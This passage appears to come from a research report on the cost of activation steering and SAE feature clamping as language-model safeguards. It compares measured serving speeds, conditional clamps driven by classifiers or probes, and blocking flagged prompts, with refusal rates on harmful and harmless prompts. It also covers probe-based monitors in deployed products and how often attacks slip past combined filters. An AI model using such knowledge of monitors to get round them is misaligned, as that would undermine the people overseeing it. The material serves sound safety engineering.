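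Adding a fixed amount to a feature avoids the problem with any of these encoders. Assogba and colleagues checked this for their own defence, which shifts many features by fixed amounts. They combined the shifts into one vector in advance and compared the result with the full SAE procedure at nearly 16,000 token positions per model. The average difference was less than one part in a million. Adding the vector took 0.07 to 0.08 milliseconds per token, while the full procedure took 0.9 to 2.2 milliseconds. For a model that produces a token every 20 milliseconds, an extra 2.2 milliseconds would add 11% to the time.

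### Measured serving speeds

Operation counts are only a rough guide to delay, since software can slow a model even when the added arithmetic is trivial. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built steering into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and timed it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their steering vectors contained only zeros, so steering did not change the length of the outputs. Herbster and colleagues' timings of Llama 3.3 70B include their method that moves tokens to a target. That method is close to a one-feature clamp, because it reads one number per token and sets it to a fixed value when it falls below a threshold.

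| Steering | Tokens per second, unsteered | Tokens per second, steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model, move to target, one request at a time | 16.43 | 16.44 | +0.1% |
| 1.5B model, one layer, one request at a time, short answers | 67.76 | 60.61 | −10.6% |
| 1.5B model, one layer, many requests, short answers | 10,248 | 9,194 | −10.3% |
| 1.5B model, one layer, many requests, long answers | 7,563 | 7,244 | −4.2% |
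| 1.5B model, all 28 layers, many requests, long answers | 7,563 | 7,074 | −6.5% |

Steering the large model had no measurable effect on speed, but steering the small one slowed it by 4% to 11%, even at a single layer. Adding one vector takes a few thousand operations out of about 3 billion, too few to explain the slowdown, and steering all 28 layers was only slightly slower than steering one. Most of the slowdown therefore seems to come from the code that interrupts the model to apply the steering, which takes up a smaller share of a larger model's running time.

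The choice of serving software affects speed much more. With many requests and long answers, Xu and colleagues measured 653 and 317 tokens per second for two older steering libraries, less than a tenth of EasySteer's speed. Neither library runs on vLLM, which probably explains much of the gap. An evaluator who times a clamp in a research library should also time the unclamped model in the same library, or the clamp will appear to slow the model far more than it does.

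None of these tests ran a full SAE on a busy server. Herbster and colleagues timed one request at a time and make no claim about batches. Xu and colleagues added vectors, so they did not need an encoder. The available evidence about a top-k SAE clamp in production is therefore the operation count and the timings of the isolated steering step.

Steering can also change the length of answers, which tokens per second doesn't measure. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) steers a model only when it is uncertain about its next step. This slowed two small Qwen3 models by just under 2%, but they wrote 3% to 4% fewer tokens, so the average request finished slightly sooner. By contrast, when Herbster and colleagues added a strong constant vector for compassion to Llama, the average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, which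 would nearly triple the computation spent on writing each answer. An evaluator should therefore report the time and computation per completed request, including answers that run to the token limit.

### The delay from a conditional clamp

Conditional clamping requires running a detector as well as a clamp. The 7-billion-parameter classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used is nearly twice the size of Phi-3 Mini, so it needed about 14 billion operations per prompt token, compared with 7.6 billion for the model. For a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the detector would add about 90% to the computation, far more than the SAE would add.

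A probe would remove almost all of that, but it would add a different delay. It can classify the whole prompt only after the model has processed it without the clamp. To clamp the prompt tokens as well, the operator would have to process them again from the clamped layer onwards. In Phi-3 Mini, where the clamp comes after the sixth of 32 layers, that means repeating about four fifths of the work on each flagged prompt.

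The operator could clamp only the answer and not the prompt, but the effect may be much weaker. Using the method that moves tokens to a target, Herbster and colleagues raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 77 by steering every token, but only to 42 by steering the answer alone. Steering for refusal might behave differently, so the developer would need to test both options.

### Clamping or blocking after detection

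An operator could block a flagged request instead of clamping features. The classifier for the conditional clamp on Phi-3 Mini flags an estimated 73% of harmful Wild Guard prompts and 5% of harmless ones, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. The last column assumes that the system blocks every flagged prompt and that the unmodified model handles the rest.

| Wild Guard prompts | No intervention | Clamp flagged prompts at 12 | Block flagged prompts |
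|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 58.33% | 85.90% | about 89% |
| Harmless, refused | 6.03% | 9.10% | about 11% |

Blocking would stop about 3 more of every 100 harmful prompts than clamping, but would also refuse 1 to 2 more of every 100 harmless ones. With the clamp, about a third of the harmless prompts that the classifier flags still get answers, but from a model whose MMLU and GSM8K scores have fallen to about 36%. A wrong answer may be worse for these users than a refusal, because they can at least see that a refusal hasn't helped them.

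A weaker clamp would reduce answer quality less but stop fewer attacks. By the same calculation, a conditional clamp at 10 would refuse about 82% of harmful prompts and 8% of harmless ones. Compared with blocking, it would allow 7 more harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts and avoid about 3 false refusals per 100 harmless ones. Whether an operator should accept this depends on how dangerous the harmful answers are and how common harmful requests are.

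A cascade could also handle the borderline prompts for which O'Brien and colleagues suggest clamping. It sends them to a larger classifier, and the model answers normally any that pass. Clamping would avoid running the second classifier, but this would save little, since the whole probe cascade adds only about 1% to the computation, and clamping would be much less discriminating. Suppose an operator clamped the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates, and the model refused 40% of it, roughly the rate for harmless Wild Guard prompts with Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature clamped at 10. The system would then refuse 2.2% of all traffic, 44 times as much as the cascade. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different models and traffic, but the gap is wide.

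An always-on clamp is easier to justify, because it also acts on harmful requests that the detector misses. If a filter missed 5% of attacks and a clamp missed 30%, the two together would miss only 1.5% if their failures were independent. They may not be, since a prompt that disguises its purpose could get past both. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. This supports using a model's internal activations alongside an outside classifier. But a probe only reads the activations, so it doesn't reduce the model's capability, and a developer should add one before considering a clamp.

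Clamping may be more useful where blocking is too crude. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. An operator might want the model to give a flagged request a cautious, general answer instead of a refusal. A clamp might produce such an answer, but so could an extra instruction in the prompt, without editing the model's activations. A fair test would send the same flagged requests to the clamped model and to an unclamped model with the extra instruction, then compare how much useful and harmful detail each answer contained.

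A filter also can't replace a clamp that targets something other than refusal, because it can reject a flattering or biased answer but can't write a better one. The system could regenerate the answer, but that adds delay and may produce the same fault. For goals like honesty, the main alternatives to a clamp are therefore prompting and training.

### Evidence of use in products

The production safeguards that Google and Anthropic describe in these papers read activations but don't change them. Google's probes run in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues note that a high probe score can trigger a mitigation in place of the normal answer, so the same probe could in principle switch on a clamp. One of Anthropic's ideas for future research is to feed classifier signals directly into how a model generates its answers, which would be closer to conditional clamping than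 anything in its current system.

Two public services did change features. Anthropic put its bridge model online for 24 hours in 2024 as a demonstration. Later that year, Goodfire, the company behind Auto Steer, offered developers an interface for steering features in their own applications. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024) suggests using it to adjust the length and technical detail of answers for different customers, or to make a service agent offer larger discounts when a customer seems angry. According to a notice added in February 2026, the company has deprecated the interface. The notice gives no reason, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that customers found the capability loss too high.
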